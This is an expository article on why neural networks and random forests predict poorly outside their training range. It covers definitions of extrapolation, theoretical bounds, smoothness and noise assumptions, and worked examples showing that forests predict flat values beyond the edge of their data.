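# Why neural networks and random forests fail outside their training range

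## What extrapolation means for a learned model

In machine learning, extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the examples a model learned from. People often need such predictions, as when chemists ask about compounds that nobody has made or forecasters ask about storms larger than any on record. Random forests and neural networks, two of the most common kinds of learned model, are often excellent inside their training range but usually poor outside it. The reasons are how these models learn and what the usual checks on them measure.

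Neural networks and random forests are both supervised learning methods. They learn from examples, each of which pairs an input x (a list of numbers called features) with a response y. An algorithm searches for a function f whose output f(x) is close to y. In a table of brake tests, for example, the features are a car's speed, between 30 and 80 km/h, and whether the road was wet, and the response is the braking distance in metres. A loss function ℓ measures the error on each example, usually as the squared error (f(x) − y)² for numerical responses. Training lowers the average loss over the examples, which is called the training error.

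Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, set out the problem with two probability distributions. The examples come from a training distribution P, and the cases on which people later use the model come from a test distribution Q. The user cares about the expected loss under Q,

R(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

while training lowers an average over a sample from P. Mathematical guarantees that a small training error brings a small R(f) typically require P and Q to be the same.

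### How trees, forests and networks learn

A decision tree divides the input space into cells called leaves. The algorithm starts with all the training examples in one group, tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the cut that leaves the responses on each side closest to their own average. It cuts each side again in the same way until the groups are small or further cuts gain too little. To make a prediction, the tree follows the thresholds to a leaf and returns the average training response there. A car at 120 km/h lands in the same leaf as the cars at 80 km/h, so the tree predicts their average braking distance, roughly 35 metres on a dry road, though a car braking equally hard from 120 km/h needs about 80 metres. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) describes the same behaviour in tree-based models of ships, which return whatever they learned at the edge of the training range for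 any input beyond it.

A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, often hundreds. Each tree is grown on its own random resample of the examples, which repeats some rows and omits others, and usually considers only a random subset of the features at each cut. Because the trees make different errors, their average is steadier than any single tree's prediction, but it is still a weighted average of training responses.

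A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the basic neural network, has no cells. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The next layer takes these results as its inputs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole network as

f(x) = σ_N(W_N ⋯ σ_1(W_1 x + b_1) ⋯ + b_N).

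The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, f consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. Training starts from random weights. The algorithm computes the loss on a batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. To make a prediction, the network runs once with the weights fixed. Training therefore fits the function where there are examples, and its values elsewhere are a by-product of the same weights.

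### What a test set measures

A low training error is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new data, since a large enough model can memorise its examples. The standard check is the test error, which is the loss on a randomly chosen part of the data held back from training. The held-back rows also come from P, so the test error estimates the expected loss under P, and does so accurately with enough rows.

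Test error carries no information about inputs that the data distribution P never produces. If a model of braking distance is trained and tested only on speeds up to 100 km/h, changing its predictions above 100 km/h leaves both its training error and its test error unchanged. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP on the sine function between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π, which is worse than the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere.

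In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) complains that "generalization" in statistics and machine learning usually refers to performance on a test set from the same distribution as the training set. He reserves "extrapolation" for success across distributions. One of his examples is a system from Google's Verily for diagnosing retinopathy, an eye disease. It matched human diagnosticians in the laboratory but did very poorly in field trials in Thailand, where the lighting was bad and the images had lower resolution. This is distribution shift, meaning that Q differs from P. A narrower definition of extrapolation separates such a shift from the question of whether the Thai images lay outside everything the training distribution could have produced.

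The narrower definition rests on the support of the training distribution: the region of inputs where P puts any probability, or the training range for short. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, write D for this region and g for the true function, choose a distribution 𝒫 over inputs outside D, and define the extrapolation error of f as

E_{x∼𝒫}[ℓ(f(x), g(x))].

Extrapolation error is the expected loss over a distribution 𝒫 of inputs that lie entirely outside the training data. Its size depends on the choice of 𝒫. For example, a model of braking distance may have a small extrapolation error at 85 km/h and an enormous one at 200 km/h, even though both speeds are outside its training data.

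### Four kinds of new case

An ordinary new input lies within the training range, such as a car at 53 km/h when the table holds cars at 52 and 54. The mix of inputs can also shift without leaving the range. Suppose that cars above 60 km/h make up a tenth of the brake tests and half of the later traffic. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Extrapolate* that guarantees still hold under such a shift as long as the ratio of test density to training density is bounded. If the test distribution Q gives no input more than κ times the weight that the training distribution P gives it, the expected loss under Q is at most κ times the expected loss under P. In the car example, κ is 5 if the mix within each speed group stays the same, so the expected loss in later traffic is at most five times that in the brake tests.

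Outside the training range, the training density is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit and the bound provides no guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) gives a clear example with three features between 0 and 1, a response of 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, and test inputs whose features all lie between 1.3 and 2. A milder test set has features between 0.8 and 1.5. Each feature's test range partly overlaps its training range, but if the inputs are spread evenly, only about 2 in 100 have all three features inside the training range.

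In the harder of those two tests, the true response before noise is always at least 7.8, while the training responses stop near 6, so the outputs also lie beyond any in the training data. Either inputs or outputs can be new without the other. The sine function past π, for example, has new inputs but repeats familiar outputs. An estimate can also go beyond the recorded outputs when the input is familiar. A few hundred stops at 80 km/h will probably not include the one-in-2,000 worst case, so estimating it means going past the longest distance on record. Engelke and colleagues treat such estimates as a second type of extrapolation, and *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, tests mostly for answers above the training maximum. Below, "extrapolation" refers to inputs unless stated otherwise.

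New combinations of familiar values are easy to miss because checking one feature at a time will not reveal them. The brake table might cover dry roads at all speeds but wet roads only below 50 km/h, which would make a wet road at 70 km/h a new combination. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a training set of small hearts and large squares and a test set of large hearts and small squares. Each size and shape is familiar, but the test pairs had zero probability in training, so Netanyahu and colleagues class them as a special case of inputs outside the support. Schott's group trained more than 2,000 models on this and related tasks, which involve predicting shape, size and other factors from an image. When one factor left its training range, the models tended to predict a value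 for it from inside the old range, while their predictions of the other factors stayed fairly accurate.

### Is all prediction extrapolation?

Under a rival definition, a prediction is interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the data points and extrapolation if it falls outside. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) defines a convex combination of data points as a weighted sum of them, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The convex hull is the set of all such combinations. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

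*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that when data has hundreds of features, a typical new point lies outside the hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same distribution. A point is outside the hull if at least one weighted sum of its features exceeds the same sum for every training point. This seldom happens to a new point with two features, but with hundreds there are so many possible sums that it usually happens for at least one. For points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball, a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi implies that keeping new points inside the hull takes about 2^(d/2)/d training examples. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 dimensions. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020)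 had already made the same point for data of high intrinsic dimension.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. In three standard collections, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they kept more pixels of each image. To test whether a trained network rearranges its inputs so that new ones fall inside the hull, they randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs computes for each image. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull; with 20, 26%; with 30, 1%. They concluded that current models practically always extrapolate and that, since these models work so well, whether an input lies inside the hull is no guide to whether the prediction will be right.

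The usual reply accepts this geometry but rejects the convex hull as the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation. Natural images occupy a thin, curved part of the space of all pixel values, and a hull does not follow curves. If two training points lie at the ends of an arc, a new point halfway along the arc is between them, but it lies outside their hull, which is the straight chord. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to measure position along the curve instead. He trained image classifiers, took the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, and used a second network to compress them into a few coordinates and reconstruct them from those. Eight coordinates, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and nearly all test images lay inside the hull in those coordinates.

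The reply's evidence from four dimensions is weaker than it looks, because tens of thousands of points in four dimensions will enclose most new points whatever they represent. Balestriero's group had also shown that common methods of reducing dimension can make points appear enclosed when none of them is. The evidence from 16 dimensions is harder to dismiss. About half of the test images fell outside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two groups. Whether an image lay inside or outside the hull was an unreliable guide to whether the network classified it correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better guide, with some exceptions among the weakest networks. These were small classifiers tested on two simple image collections. Still, both sides agree that the hull is a poor predictor of error, and Freeborn is probably right that most predictions of deep networks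 fall outside the hull but close to the curved region where the data lie.

Conversely, a model may have to extrapolate even inside the hull. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) points out that the hull can contain large areas without any data, especially when features are correlated. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small MLPs on only two distinct inputs, 0 and 1. All of them were right at both inputs, but their predictions between 0 and 1, inside the hull, differed widely depending on the random starting weights.

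From here on, extrapolation means prediction for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. A new photograph from the same source as the training photographs counts as inside, even if it lies outside their convex hull, and an input in an empty gap between two clusters of data counts as outside. An extrapolated prediction may still be correct. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which networks stay accurate much further from the training data than pessimistic guarantees imply.

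Using the support also has a drawback, because nobody observes it. Many textbook distributions, including the bell curve, put some probability everywhere, so strictly speaking, no point lies outside their support. For practical work, Engelke and colleagues therefore prefer to compare a point with the range of the sample, because estimates get worse where data are scarce. With field data such as river flows or weather records, researchers have to use the sample range. In a controlled experiment, they know the range because they set it themselves.

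## Proof that training data alone cannot settle what happens outside their range

Functions that agree throughout a training range can differ by any amount outside it. Suppose the range runs from −π to π. Take any function f that fits the training data, and let h(x) be e^(−1/(x−π)) for x above π and zero elsewhere. For any constant c, the function f(x) + c·h(x) equals f inside the range, so it has the same training error and the same error on test data from that range. Adding c·h also introduces no kink or jump at π, because h is infinitely smooth. Each value of c gives a different continuation above π, and more data from the same range would not rule out any of them.

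Nobody would seriously propose c·h(x) as a law of nature, so Aguilar and colleagues use a less artificial pair. They compare sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!,

which is the first five terms of the infinite series for the sine. Between −π and π, the root-mean-square difference between the two functions is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's own root-mean-square size. Past π the highest power takes over:

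| x | sin(x) | Degree-9 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.96 | 0.09 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

Both functions are smooth and have short formulas. Measurements that stop at π and are accurate to two decimal places give no reason to favour either one.

### The limit on any test

Suppose a user has narrowed the possibilities to two functions, P₁ and P₂, knows both formulas, and only wants to find out which one produced the data. This is a far easier task than learning a function from scratch. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues limits how well anyone can do it. There are n examples, with inputs drawn from the training distribution, and each response is the true function's value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between P₁ and P₂ over the training distribution (or any upper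 limit on it). Then for every possible test,

worst-case probability of picking the right function ≤ Φ(t/2), where t = √n·ε/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. "Worst-case" means the lower of the test's success rates when P₁ is true and when P₂ is true. Using the lower rate prevents a test that always outputs "P₁" from appearing perfect when P₁ is true.

With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, t is 10 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. So the best possible test has a worst-case success rate of at most about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the sine and its polynomial, with ε = 0.0016 and the same n and σ, the limit is about 52%.

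The lower of the two success rates is at most their average, so it is enough to bound the average. For fixed inputs, P₁ and P₂ give two lists of n noise-free responses, and the best test picks the list closer to the observed responses. Its average success rate is Φ(S/2σ), where S is the distance between the lists (the square root of the summed squared differences). Over random draws of the inputs, S² averages at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) is a concave function of v, its average over these draws, with v = S², is at most its value at the average v, which is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ).

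This argument holds however the test works, so it covers training error, error on held-back data and cross-validation, in which one holds back parts of the training data in turn and chooses the model with the lowest error on them.

The bound is uninformative when there is little noise or a lot of data. With 10,000 data points instead of 100, the first example has t = 5 and a limit of 99.4%, which is hardly a restriction. Without noise, a single reading at x = π is enough to distinguish the sine's value, 0, from the polynomial's, 0.007. But ruling out one polynomial does not determine how the function continues outside the range. The degree-15 polynomial from the same series differs from the sine by roughly a ten-millionth over the range, and it also eventually diverges. For the functions f and f + c·h, ε is exactly zero, so the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data and any level of noise.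 These exact ties make the general problem impossible. The proposition adds a measure of how much data it takes to distinguish two functions that nearly tie.

With noise of σ = 0.2, telling the sine from the degree-9 polynomial with a worst-case success rate of 90% would take at least 100,000 examples from inside the training range. A single measurement at x = 5, where the functions differ by about 1, would identify the right one more than 99% of the time.

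### Cross-validation and validation beyond the boundary

Aguilar and colleagues tested this difference in a model-selection experiment. They sampled 200 values of sin(x) for x between −π and 0, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and fitted four models by least squares: a weighted sum of sin(x) and cos(x), a degree-7 polynomial, a degree-9 polynomial and a straight line. The first model uses the right feature map, the transformation applied to the inputs before fitting. It had the lowest error under five-fold cross-validation in 81.3% of 300 trials, and the degree-7 or degree-9 polynomial did in the other 56. When they scored the models on 100 points between 0 and π, just beyond the training range, the first model had the lowest error in all 300 trials. The two success rates stayed at about 80% and 100% when they varied the noise from 0.001 to 1.

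Inside the training range, the right model and both polynomials can fit the curve to within the noise. Their cross-validation errors are therefore nearly equal and consist mostly of noise that no model could predict. The right model does slightly better because it has fewer coefficients and so fits less of the noise. This is probably why it has the lowest error in four trials out of five, rather than the one in three expected by chance. In the remaining trials, a polynomial has the lowest error by chance. Beyond 0, the polynomials diverge from the curve, and their errors soon become much larger than the noise.

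The 100% success rate came from a validation strip as wide as the whole training range. When Aguilar's group narrowed the strip to 0.6% of that width, the rate fell to between 57% and 69%, depending on the number of points in the strip, which is worse than cross-validation. A strip 5% as wide as the training range gave 82% with 25 points and 90% with 100, and one 20% as wide gave about 99%. Success depends on the same kind of ratio as in the proposition: the gap between the candidates in the strip, times the square root of the number of points there, divided by the noise. The group tried 144 combinations of width, number of points and noise. All 71 with a ratio of at least 6 beat cross-validation, and 69 of the other 73 did not.

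The comparison also favours the strip, because the strip adds 100 labelled examples from the region where the candidates disagree. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in this experiment was too low for the proposition to set a useful limit, so it does not explain the errors of cross-validation, which come from a weaker form of the same ambiguity.

Someone who had data from beyond the boundary would presumably want to train on them too, and would then face the same question at the new boundary. In practice, one can hold back the outermost part of the existing data and choose the model that predicts it best. This tests the models only over that strip, and a model that predicts it well can still go wrong further out.

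### Mitchell's case for bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

The idea that learning from data requires assumptions is much older, and Aguilar and colleagues trace it to Tom Mitchell's 1980 report on the need for biases in learning. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to choose one function over another when both fit the data equally well. Suppose the task is to label inputs "yes" or "no", and any labelling is possible. For every labelling that fits the training examples and gives a new input "yes", another fits them equally well and gives it "no". A learner without a bias has no grounds for choosing either answer. The only assumption here is that every labelling is possible, and the argument applies to a new input between two training examples as much as to one far from them.

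David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 show that if all labellings are equally likely, every learning algorithm, including one that uses cross-validation, has the same expected error on inputs missing from the training set. Under that premise, braking distances at 52 and 54 km/h would carry no information about the distance at 53. No real learning problem is like that, and the theorems no longer apply once we assume that the function being learned is smooth.

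Assuming that the function is smooth does not help to choose between the sine and its polynomial, because both are smooth. The proposition needs only noise and two functions that nearly agree on the training range. Its limit depends on the sample size, while Wolpert's result is the same for any number of examples. A few measurements beyond π separate the sine from the polynomial, but in Wolpert's setting extra measurements would give no information about the inputs still unmeasured.

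Aguilar and colleagues conclude that assuming more regularity leaves their proposition unchanged, but this is true only of assumptions that both candidates satisfy. Assuming that the unknown function never exceeds 1, for example, rules out the polynomial. They reply that such an assumption supplies information that the training range lacks. This is right, but without data from outside the range, an assumption is the only way to get that information. Preferring the simpler formula would be another assumption of this kind. For some assumptions, a theorem establishes how far outside the training range they constrain the function.

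### Bounds on derivatives

The strongest assumptions fix the form of the whole function. If it is a straight line, two exact points determine it everywhere, and if it repeats with a known period, one full period is enough. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) makes the much weaker assumption that the function behaves no more extremely outside the training range than inside it. For a chosen order q, the q-th derivative in each direction must stay everywhere between the lowest and highest values it takes within the range.

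Taylor's theorem then gives bounds at any new point by extending the function from a starting point inside the training range, where the function and its derivatives are known. The only unknown is the last term, which contains the q-th derivative at some point between the starting point and the new one. Replacing that derivative with its highest value in the training range gives an upper bound, and replacing it with its lowest gives a lower bound. The final bounds are the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound across all starting points.

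Between −π and π, the sine has slopes between −1 and 1, and it equals 0 at π. With q = 1, its value at a distance d beyond π must therefore lie between −d and d. With q = 2, the bounds also depend on the slope at π, which is −1, and become −d − d²/2 and −d + d²/2. At d = 0.5, where the true value is −0.48, the first interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the second is much narrower, from −0.63 to −0.38. At 2π, where the true value is 0, the first runs from −3.1 to 3.1 and the second is wider, from −8.1 to 1.8.

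So the guarantee is an interval at any distance from the training range, and the interval usually widens with distance. If the function is exactly linear within the range, its lowest and highest slopes are equal and the bounds become a single line. Users who need one number can take the midpoint, which Pfister and Bühlmann prove has the smallest worst-case expected squared error. For the sine with q = 1, the midpoint is zero everywhere past π, which is cautious but not useful. Pfister and Bühlmann also suggest dividing the interval's width by the standard deviation of the noise, and being wary of any single-number prediction where the result is above 1.

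The assumption rules out the Taylor polynomial as a continuation of the sine, because the polynomial's slope reaches 21 at 2π. But if the polynomial were the true function, the bounds computed from the training range would be almost the same, and the true value of 11.9 at 2π would lie far outside them.

### Monotonicity, and noise that enters before the function

Braking distance rises with speed, but this alone does not determine how much it rises beyond the fastest speed tested. The increase could be a millimetre or a kilometre. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) proves that two monotone functions, meaning functions that only rise or only fall, can agree throughout the training range and differ by an arbitrarily large amount at any distance beyond it.

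An assumption about where noise enters makes it possible to learn something about what happens outside the training range. The usual model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise η after applying the function g. The alternative, Y = g(X + η), adds it before. Suppose the table of braking distances lists the speed each driver aimed for, up to 80 km/h, and drivers miss their target by up to 5 km/h either way. Some of the stops listed at 80 km/h were made from nearly 85. The table therefore includes braking distances from speeds above 80 km/h, but it does not mark which ones they are.

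We can find them because braking distance increases monotonically with speed. The longest stops at each listed speed therefore come from the drivers who overshot it the most. If drivers overshoot and undershoot equally often, the median distance at each listed speed is the braking distance for exactly that speed. Suppose 1% of stops at a listed 70 km/h are longer than the median stop at 74 km/h. Then 1% of drivers overshoot by more than 4 km/h. If the misses follow the same distribution at every speed, 1% of drivers also overshoot 80 km/h by more than 4 km/h. The distance that 1% of stops at a listed 80 km/h exceed must then be the braking distance at 84 km/h.

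A model fitted only to the average response discards this information. Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen propose, trains a neural network with random noise as an extra input, so that its outputs reproduce the whole distribution of responses at each x. Their main theorem assumes unlimited data, a function g that is nonlinear, strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and symmetric noise with a maximum size η_max. Under these conditions, engression is guaranteed to recover g exactly up to η_max beyond the boundary, but no further. In the braking example, that limit is 85 km/h. A larger η_max extends the range, although noise usually makes estimation harder. For finite data, they prove that if the steepness of g is limited, the estimate converges to g over the extended range as the sample grows.

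This does extrapolate in x, but it works because the data already contain responses from slightly beyond the boundary. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using the lowest quarter of the predictor's readings. The engression networks' predictions followed the data for some distance past the boundary and then drifted moderately. When networks of the same design were trained by least squares, their predictions scattered widely as soon as they left the training range.

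The noise assumption can be false. Shen and Meinshausen give an example where the true function is quadratic, the noise is added after the function is applied, and the training data have only two distinct inputs. Infinitely many quadratics pass through two points, so least squares can give any value at other inputs. Engression converges to the straight line through the two points, which is wrong but is unique and does not give extreme values.

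Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, instead make an assumption about the edge of the data. After transforming the predictor and the response to a common distribution, they assume that the median response approaches a simple, nearly linear function of the predictor at the extremes. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, gives reasons to expect this, and they show that it holds for broad classes of models, whether the noise is added before or after the function is applied. They prove that as the edge of the training data moves outwards, the relative error shrinks to zero over a region that extends well past that edge. How far the region extends depends on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. This result describes a limit, so it does not by itself bound the error for a particular sample.

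### Analytic smoothness

A much stronger smoothness assumption is that the function is holomorphic, or analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it around every point, including complex inputs near the real ones. By a classical theorem, the exact values of such a function on any interval, however short, determine its continuation. But this guarantee fails if the data contain even small errors. The sine and its Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic everywhere and differ by at most 0.007 on the training range, yet they differ by about 800 at 3π.

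*Into the danger zone* describes the trade-off in choosing a polynomial's degree when extrapolating functions of one variable. If the training range is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and a polynomial of degree n is fitted there, errors inside the range can grow by a factor of up to about n·ζⁿ when the polynomial is used out to ω, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). For degree 10, this factor is about 840 at ω = 1.1 and about 5 million at ω = 2. With perfect data, the error outside the range still falls exponentially as the degree rises, provided that the function is holomorphic over a large enough region of complex inputs. With imperfect data, the degree has to stay low to keep the fit stable, and the error falls much more slowly.

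The paper's main theorems are about functions of many variables, even infinitely many, that are smoother in the later variables than in the earlier ones. If m training examples are spread evenly over a box in which every variable runs from −1 to 1, then with high probability the largest error anywhere in a bigger box shrinks roughly as m^(1−1/p), apart from logarithmic factors and noise. Here p is between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks faster when p is smaller. With p = 1/2, ten times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth. This holds for any distribution of test inputs within the bigger box, including one that never overlaps with the training range.

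How big the box can be depends on the function. The theory assigns each variable a number bᵢ, which is small if the function is very smooth in that variable, and gives the function an overall smoothness budget, here written s. If every side of the box grows by the same factor ω, the numbers bᵢ must fall off quickly enough, and their sum B must satisfy

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1)·B < s.

For p = 1/2, the ratio s/B must exceed about 2.8 for a box 10% wider than the training range, and about 51 for a box twice as wide. If the bᵢ decrease fast enough, the box's width can grow without limit in the later variables.

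These guarantees are strong, but only for functions that qualify. Many solutions of differential equations qualify when treated as functions of the equations' parameters, but a response with a sharp threshold does not. The theorems cover polynomials and neural networks with tanh activations, though those networks are specially constructed to imitate polynomials and differ from the ones people normally train. Noise also limits the guarantees, adding a term to the error bound proportional to the square root of the summed squared errors over all m examples, divided by log²(m). If every measurement has an error of similar size, this term eventually grows as more data are added.

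## What random forests predict outside their data

Outside the range of its training data, a random forest of ordinary regression trees predicts about the same response as it does at the edge of that range. This follows from how a forest averages, so it holds whatever the data.

### A weighted average of training responses

Call the new input x the query, and let L_b(x) be the leaf of tree b that contains it. Since the tree predicts the average response in that leaf, each training example there has a weight of 1 divided by the number of examples in the leaf, and every other example has a weight of 0. Averaging the predictions of the B trees amounts to averaging these weights. Example i ends up with the weight

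wᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b 1{xᵢ ∈ L_b(x)} / |L_b(x)|,

where 1{…} equals 1 if example i is in the leaf and 0 if not, and |L_b(x)| is the number of examples in the leaf. An example that a resample repeats counts each time. The forest's prediction is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ.

Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, use this formula to treat the forest as a local average, in which an example counts for more if it often shares a leaf with the query and if those leaves are small. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests in 2001, measured the similarity of two points by the share of trees in which they fall into the same leaf, without dividing by leaf size. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, found that weighting the responses by this share does not reproduce the forest's predictions. They proved that dividing by leaf size reproduces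 them exactly if each example's prediction comes only from trees grown without it.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1 in each tree, and therefore in the forest, so the prediction must lie between the smallest and largest training responses. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) illustrates this limit with corn yields in Iowa, which have generally risen as varieties and farming methods improved. A forest trained on past harvests cannot forecast a record yield, even if the trend points to one. For the 2015 harvest, the forest's root-mean-square error was just over 10% higher than linear regression's.

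Forests are also limited in how they respond to inputs. In the braking example, the predicted distance no longer rises with speed once a car is above the highest speed threshold in any tree, but it can still change with the other features. At 200 km/h, a forest may predict a longer stop on a wet road than on a dry one, but that difference comes from stops from the highest speeds in the training data.

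### A worked example

Suppose a random forest is trained on five points, x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with y = 2x. Each tree is trained on a sample of five points drawn at random with replacement, and splits the sample until every leaf holds a single value of x. Each split falls midway between two neighbouring sampled values, so no split lies above 4.5. A query at x = 10 therefore always lands in the leaf with the largest sampled x. If that value is k, the tree predicts 2k.

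The probability that all five draws are k or less is (k/5)⁵, so the probability that the largest is exactly k is (k/5)⁵ − ((k − 1)/5)⁵.

| Largest point sampled | Probability | Tree's prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67232 | 10 | 6.7232 |
| 4 | 0.24992 | 8 | 1.9994 |
| 3 | 0.06752 | 6 | 0.4051 |
| 2 | 0.00992 | 4 | 0.0397 |
| 1 | 0.00032 | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Sum | 1 | | 9.168 |

The expected prediction is about 9.17 at x = 10, where the true value is 20, and still 9.17 at x = 100, where the true value is 200. It is also 9.17 at x = 5, where the data contain a response of exactly 10, so the error starts slightly inside the edge of the training range. More data from the same range would fix only the error near the edge. With 1,000 points spread evenly from 1 to 5, the prediction at 5 and everywhere beyond would be about 9.995.

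Leaves in real forests often hold several examples. Averaging them lowers the plateau further when the response is rising, and it also pulls predictions towards the middle inside the training range. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares models of a Canadian Coast Guard ship's fuel use on held-back data. Apart from outliers, the ship burned between about 240 and 1,150 litres an hour, but the forest's predictions ranged only from 445 to 845. Predictions from any model that predicts an average should span a somewhat narrower range than the data, because they leave out the noise. But ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, reproduced the observed range closely, so most of the narrowing probably came from the forest.

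A flat prediction is correct if the true response levels off, and some modellers choose it deliberately. Buriticá and Engelke mention insurance and fire-risk models that often hold the response constant above the largest observation or exclude cases beyond it. *A machine learning approach to estimating HI deficiency in galaxies* (2026) uses a forest of 300 trees to estimate galaxies' shortage of atomic hydrogen, and it also excludes galaxies whose properties fall outside the range of the training set.

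### Nearest neighbours with a learned distance

In the worked example, the prediction at 10 comes mostly from the training points closest to it. *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors* (Lin and Jeon, 2006) showed that all random forests are a kind of nearest-neighbour method. The simplest case is a forest with one example per leaf and no resampling. A training point is a layered nearest neighbour of the query if the box with those two points at opposite corners and sides parallel to the axes contains no other training point.

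If each leaf holds one training point, only layered nearest neighbours can have any weight. Each leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so a leaf that contains the query and a training point also contains everything in the box between them. If there were a second training point in that box, the leaf would hold two. This argument works wherever the trees make their cuts. Resampling can give weight to points further away, such as 4 and 3 in the worked example, when the closer ones are missing from a resample. For larger leaves, Lin and Jeon use the broader term k-potential nearest neighbour, for a point whose box may contain up to k − 1 other points.

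Suppose the query is higher than every training point on every feature. Its layered nearest neighbours are then the training points for which no other training point is higher on every feature, and they stay the same however far out the query moves. *On the layered nearest neighbour estimate, the bagged nearest neighbour estimate* (Biau and Devroye, 2010) points out that these are what statisticians call the maxima of a sample, which form a frontier along the upper edge of the data. Of 1,000 points scattered uniformly at random over a square, about 7 lie on this frontier on average, and doubling the sample adds less than one more.

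With so few neighbours, the prediction is also noisy. If the noise in each response has variance σ², a weighted average of L responses has a variance of at least σ²/L. Lin and Jeon used this to prove that a forest's expected squared error at any query is at least σ² divided by the expected number of layered nearest neighbours, if the cuts do not depend on the responses and each leaf holds one example. For the square, this minimum is about 4% of the noise variance at the centre, where a query has about 24 such neighbours, and about 13% beyond the upper corner. Ordinary forests use the responses to place their cuts, so the result is only a rough guide for them.

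Plain k-nearest-neighbour regression averages the responses of the k closest training points, using a distance that the user fixes in advance. Far from the data its predictions are constant, as a forest's are. In the worked example with k = 2, it predicts 9 at x = 10 and everywhere beyond. A forest instead learns its distance from the responses. Trees cut most often on the features that best separate high responses from low ones, so their leaves are narrow along those features and wide along the rest. If the brake table also recorded each car's colour, plain nearest neighbours would treat a red car and a blue car at the same speed as some distance apart, while a forest would seldom cut on colour. Lin and Jeon showed that a forest's weights adapt in this way to each feature's local importance.

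In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) describe a fully grown tree as a one-nearest-neighbour method with a learned distance. They also found that forests often smooth more, spreading the weight over more training responses, when a test input is unlike the training inputs. The learned distance makes forests better at choosing which examples to average, and the extra smoothing can help with unfamiliar inputs, but the prediction is still an average, so it lies between the lowest and highest training responses.

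Nearness in a forest also depends almost entirely on the order of each feature's values. Biau and Devroye note that layered nearest neighbours stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of a feature. Replacing speed with its logarithm therefore does not improve a forest's extrapolation.

### Classification and boosted trees

When the response is a category, each tree votes for the most common class in the query's leaf, and the forest chooses the class with the most votes. The share of votes for a class can serve as its probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the limit on outputs does no harm, but the prediction is still constant far from the training data. Suppose the five training points are labeled "no" at 1 and 2 and "yes" at 3, 4 and 5. At x = 10, a tree votes "yes" unless its resample contains only 1s and 2s, which happens with probability (2/5)⁵, or about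 1%. The forest therefore gives "yes" about 99% of the votes at 10 and at 10,000, even if the true label changes back to "no" at 6. It also cannot choose a class absent from the training data.

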